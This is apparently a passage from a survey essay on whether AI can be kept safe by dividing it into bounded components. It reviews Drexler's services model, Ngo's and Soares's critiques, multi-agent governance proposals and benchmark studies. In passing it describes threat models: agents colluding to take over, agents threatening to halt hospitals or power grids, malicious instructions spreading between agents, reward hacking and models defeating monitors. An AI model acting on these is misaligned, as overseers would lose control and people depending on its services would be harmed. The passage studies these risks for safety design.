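In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about reporting harm now conflicts with the rule about wishes, and neither takes priority. The moral module therefore permits both actions, which leaves the language model in the decision module to choose in the case where moral judgement matters most. If it decides to call for help, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service, but not whether calling was the right choice.

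GRACE therefore needs rules that cover the hard cases, an adviser who gives good corrections, and a guard that can identify what kind of action a specific step is. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the last task can be difficult when the consequences are uncertain. They report two proof-of-concept implementations and leave a full evaluation to future work.

### Governing the group

All these designs assume that someone has planned the whole system, but agents from different companies may also start working together without such a plan. The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general AI might first appear as such a "patchwork" of less general agents, and cites Drexler's AI services as a precedent. In one of its examples, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and a fourth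 coordinates the work. Together they produce a financial report that none could produce alone. Spera's theorem describes the same mechanism, except that the combined result is forbidden rather than useful.

Testing each agent will not reveal what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can solve and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A regulator would need records from many companies to do this, and they note that centralised oversight may not be possible.

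The two levels already appear in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers first assess what each subsystem, such as an agent plus the classifier that monitors it, could do on its own, and then what several could do together. They considered the second step much harder. Although testers can train one model to try to defeat its safeguards, it is hardly practical to train a thousand models to coordinate the takeover of a mock company.

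Some dangers arise only in groups of agents. Many agents could attack at once, before developers can respond, or agents that run hospitals and power grids could threaten to stop working. Agents could also cause harm without plotting together, because a malicious instruction can spread from one to another like a computer virus. For critical infrastructure, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for separate assessments of each agent and of the communication between agents, since small errors can spread through a network.

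Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade services, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They would insulate the market from the open internet and the financial system. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check their code, payments and messages before these affected the real world.

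They expect the layers to be robust together if the layers' failures are "largely uncorrelated". They also note that the agents may be copies of one base model, which they consider an advantage because it could reduce misalignment within the group. But sharing a base model would also correlate the agents' failures with each other and with those of any monitor built on that model. A spending limit or a blocked network connection is less likely to fail for the same reason, because it does not depend on a language model's judgement.

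## Whether capable AI can be kept in separate parts

Spending limits, critics and human approval protect people only while developers keep them in place. Skeptics of Drexler's proposals expect developers won't, because a system without internal boundaries will be cheaper or more capable. Some also doubt the boundaries would contain the dangerous part of intelligence.

### Pressure to remove the boundaries

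The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI agents will outcompete AI tools, so economic pressure will lead developers to turn their tools into agents. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar argument about a company that relies on AI services. Once the chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI system proposes, or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The services then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this scenario was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

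This argument is stronger against human approval than against the other boundaries. If an agent makes 200 purchases a day and a manager spends five minutes on each, approval takes almost 17 hours of managers' time a day, while a daily spending limit takes practically none. A company under competitive pressure would probably drop the approvals first and might well keep the limit, since the limit also protects it from expensive mistakes. The system would still have separate parts, but it would no longer have a person choosing among its plans, which is central to an open agency.

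### Tasks that need the whole picture

Ngo also argued that many complex tasks don't split easily, and gave writing the critique as an example. The task required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which Ngo had formed through conversations and reading and kept revising while writing. It is hard to see how a service that understands an idea would pass that understanding to a separate service that writes essays.

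Ngo argued that even if general AI has modules, people can't specify the best ones, because they don't understand how the best cognitive structures work. Ngo concluded that developers who insist on choosing, or even understanding, each module's role will lose to developers who let training decide. Drexler's services must have known tasks. Ngo pointed out that without this condition, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combined system would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

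Even well-bounded services need something to combine them. Ngo thought that an overseer that could combine them for arbitrary tasks would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods, so it might itself be the kind of agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too. If so, they disagree about how much the extra division reduces performance, a question that experiments can partly answer.

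### Where the hard problem ends up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, put a dilemma to Drexler. He argued that either the separate services lack what makes intelligence powerful, and so are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem.

One respondent in the discussion of davidad's proposal accepted the second possibility. The planner would be the powerful component, and formal specifications and verification would direct it towards the right objective. The respondent also conceded that this approach avoids the problem of building a system to which humanity could safely defer forever, and described the proposal as a compromise for a world with little time and too little theoretical progress.

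Another participant thought this made the central problem sound more ambitious than it is. They argued that people need a system that can gain understanding they don't have, in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing them. Gaining that understanding could become dangerous while AI is still building the world model, before there is any plan to verify. The reply was that modelling would mostly consolidate science people already understand, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which is the planner's job.

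This answer is more convincing for a battery factory, whose physics and economics are fairly well understood, than for a disease whose mechanism nobody knows. Building a model of the disease means discovering that mechanism, which might require the dangerous capability.

Another reply was that Soares had misread the services model, which relies on collusion among its components being fragile and does not limit their intelligence. This reply is weakest when the components are copies of the same AI model.

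### What Drexler expected, and what happened

In 2019, Drexler accepted that if end-to-end training scaled efficiently to very broad abilities, advanced AI might have no components that engineers could identify, separate and test. But he doubted that it would scale that way. He asked what inputs, architecture and objective could efficiently train a single system in conversation, driving and AI research at once, when researchers were struggling to transfer learning even between similar games.

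He also thought separate components would learn more. A system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, although this is common on playgrounds. A component that had learned about people in many settings could supply the missing knowledge.

Language models then acquired much of this breadth through one general method, predicting text. Drexler was right that a narrow task benefits from knowledge gained elsewhere, but one general model could supply that knowledge for many tasks. This supports Ngo's earlier argument that if many services need similar faculties, it is more efficient to unify them.

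In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He still thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, but wrote that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems for different services, but one general technology was now being used to translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a single general system would be more complex than a collection of services, an argument he now thought language models undercut "significantly (but not decisively)". He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had previously believed, and he expected someone to build them.

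However, companies adapted general models to particular jobs with further training and prompts, and connected them to tools and other models. Drexler concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier. These practices support his view of how companies would organise AI work, but they don't restore the older safeguard of using components that lack dangerous skills.

### When dividing the work pays

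Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested a division that keeps a component's job small. The task was to edit a 3D scene in response to requests in ordinary language. In one condition, a language model did everything. In the other, a conventional program first identified the objects and operation the user meant, wherever the request was unambiguous, and left the rest to the model. Gowda tested nine models, from one with half a billion parameters to Anthropic's frontier models, on 88 items.

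| Task | Smallest model alone | Smallest model with program | Claude Fable alone | Claude Fable with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objects | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Naming an unlabelled part | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All test items | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

With the program's help, all nine models scored 86 per cent at choosing the operation, and eight of the nine scored 91 per cent at choosing the objects. These scores hardly depend on the model because the program does nearly all of the choosing. Overall, a tiny model came within five points of a frontier model. This result is more useful because, if a tiny model is good enough, developers can have a component without dangerous skills.

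But the best model gained only one point overall and got worse at choosing operations, falling from 100 to 86 per cent. This suggests that a fixed rule that helps a weak model can hold back a strong one. The program also relies on names that a person has given to the objects in the scene. Naming was the only task Gowda could not hand to the program, and larger models were generally better at it. Ngo's objection therefore applies to naming, the step on which the rest of the division depends. The evidence comes from one kind of task, with only nine naming items and mostly single runs of the frontier models.

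A more striking success is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of a small language model, whose input contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

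It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the correct move wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With one error in 1,000 answers and no voting, the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made no errors. As with Hora's subassemblies, small units limited the damage from each failure.

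The calculation assumes that errors are independent. MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these are often signs of confusion that would lead to the same mistake again. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

This is some evidence against the first half of Soares's dilemma, since weak components together did something that far stronger models had failed to do alone. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each component only has to pass the positions of the disks to the next, and the researchers supplied the strategy in the prompt. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and they didn't test for that insight, which was Soares's main worry.

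Meyerson and colleagues also say that a component given only one small step is safer, because it is easier to isolate and audit and has less opportunity to collude. This seems right for work that people can specify in such detail. Their paper leaves open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way.

### Teams against single agents

Results vary widely on less tidy tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It matched the tools, prompts and computing budgets, so a team could not outperform a single agent simply by doing more work.

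On financial analysis, where different agents could research different sources at the same time, the average success rate rose from 35 per cent for single agents to 63 per cent for teams with a central coordinator. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time, the best kind of team 35 per cent and the worst 17 per cent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The team used much of its limited budget on messages.

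Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task. Single agents keep improving, so performance alone may not keep AI modular. The threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in results and the AI models in the study are now old.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams whose members worked separately, without anyone checking their answers, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The rate of failed tasks rose by a smaller factor, roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Central checking helped by both measures, which supports keeping a critic between a component and the final result.

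Many earlier reports of successful teams had not given the teams and single models equal computing budgets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found that teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below single models that could make repeated attempts or use a comparable budget. In one of the studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.0 per cent for a single attempt and 74.7 per cent for a simple majority vote among the agents' answers before the debate.

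If all the agents in a system start with the same information, talking to one another cannot add any. It can only help them process what they have, and more independent attempts may do that better. Pooling evidence can help only if the agents hold different evidence. Restricting each component's information for safety creates this condition, but it also makes performance depend on how well the components share what they know.

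Later comparisons mostly favour single agents. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a three-role team and a single agent both scored 0.739, although the team used two to three times as much computation. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that separating planning from execution helped weaker models modestly, but a single agent remained competitive and cheaper. It concluded that the separation mainly makes up for limits in the model's reasoning.

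How a task is divided also matters. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a comparison in which the simple method of sampling several answers from one model beat six automated team designs in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on one context-heavy task that the automated designs also failed, a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. This is the best evidence here against Ngo's view that human-specified modules will be uncompetitive, although it concerns only one task.

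Separate parts can have benefits besides raw performance. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes code together with proofs of its correctness, did better with separate subgoals when it used Gemini 3, but worse when it used Claude 4.5 or GPT-5. Either way, the subgoals made its progress easier to follow, and a developer who values that might accept a loss of a few points. The losses on the Minecraft task would be much harder to accept, and a competitor could avoid them by using one agent.

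### When training chooses the parts

People can follow a team's work if its designers choose the roles and make the components communicate in text. Training could remove both conditions. If developers reward the whole team for its final result and let training settle who does what, the roles may no longer match any task people have a name for. If the components exchange internal states (the long lists of numbers that networks compute with), there may be no written plan for a manager to read. Drexler allowed for something close to this in 2019, noting that components can be distinct and still "deeply integrated at an algorithmic and representational level". Such a system could fit his forecast of differentiated components but lose much of the transparency that made them attractive.

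An alternative is to let training produce a single network and then look for modules inside it. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical method for doing this with world models, which simulate an environment so that developers can test an AI agent before deployment. The method represents a world model as a *transducer*, a machine with a memory that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. At each step, given an input x and a memory state r, the transducer produces an output y and a new memory state r′ with probability Pr(y, r′ | x, r).

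In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid of 100 by 100 squares. A single transducer needs 10,000 memory states to record the agent's position. But left and right moves affect only the horizontal position, and up and down moves only the vertical one, so two transducers with 100 states each can do the same job. The two parts are also easier for people to understand.

The difficulty is finding such a division when nobody knows it in advance. Boyd and colleagues use the fact that a real component cannot react to inputs it has not yet received. Once the past inputs are known, future inputs should therefore reveal nothing more about a component's past outputs:

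Pr(past outputs | past and future inputs) = Pr(past outputs | past inputs).

A proposed component that breaks this rule would need information from the future, so the proposed division must be wrong. The method can search for the best-fitting arrangement by measuring how badly each one breaks the rule.

The framework covers only systems without feedback, in which outputs do not affect later inputs. It therefore excludes agents acting in the world, whose actions change what they observe next. A part may also pass the mathematical test without having a function that people recognise, which recalls Ngo's comparison with the lobes of the brain.

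Developers can instead build the modules into a network before training it. Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Horcrux*, trained a small system with a planner, a coordinator and several executors, each resembling the early language model GPT-2. They reported 34 per cent less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) when the system divided tasks into 12 to 25 steps. The evidence is very weak. They used 1,000 training examples and 50 test examples, and some categories of failure may have had no test examples. They acknowledge that the pattern could come from the network's limited capacity rather than from interpretability. Calling a module a planner also doesn't ensure that the planning happens there. Disabling each module in turn to see which abilities disappear would be a basic check, but Sahoo and Junkin left such experiments to future work.
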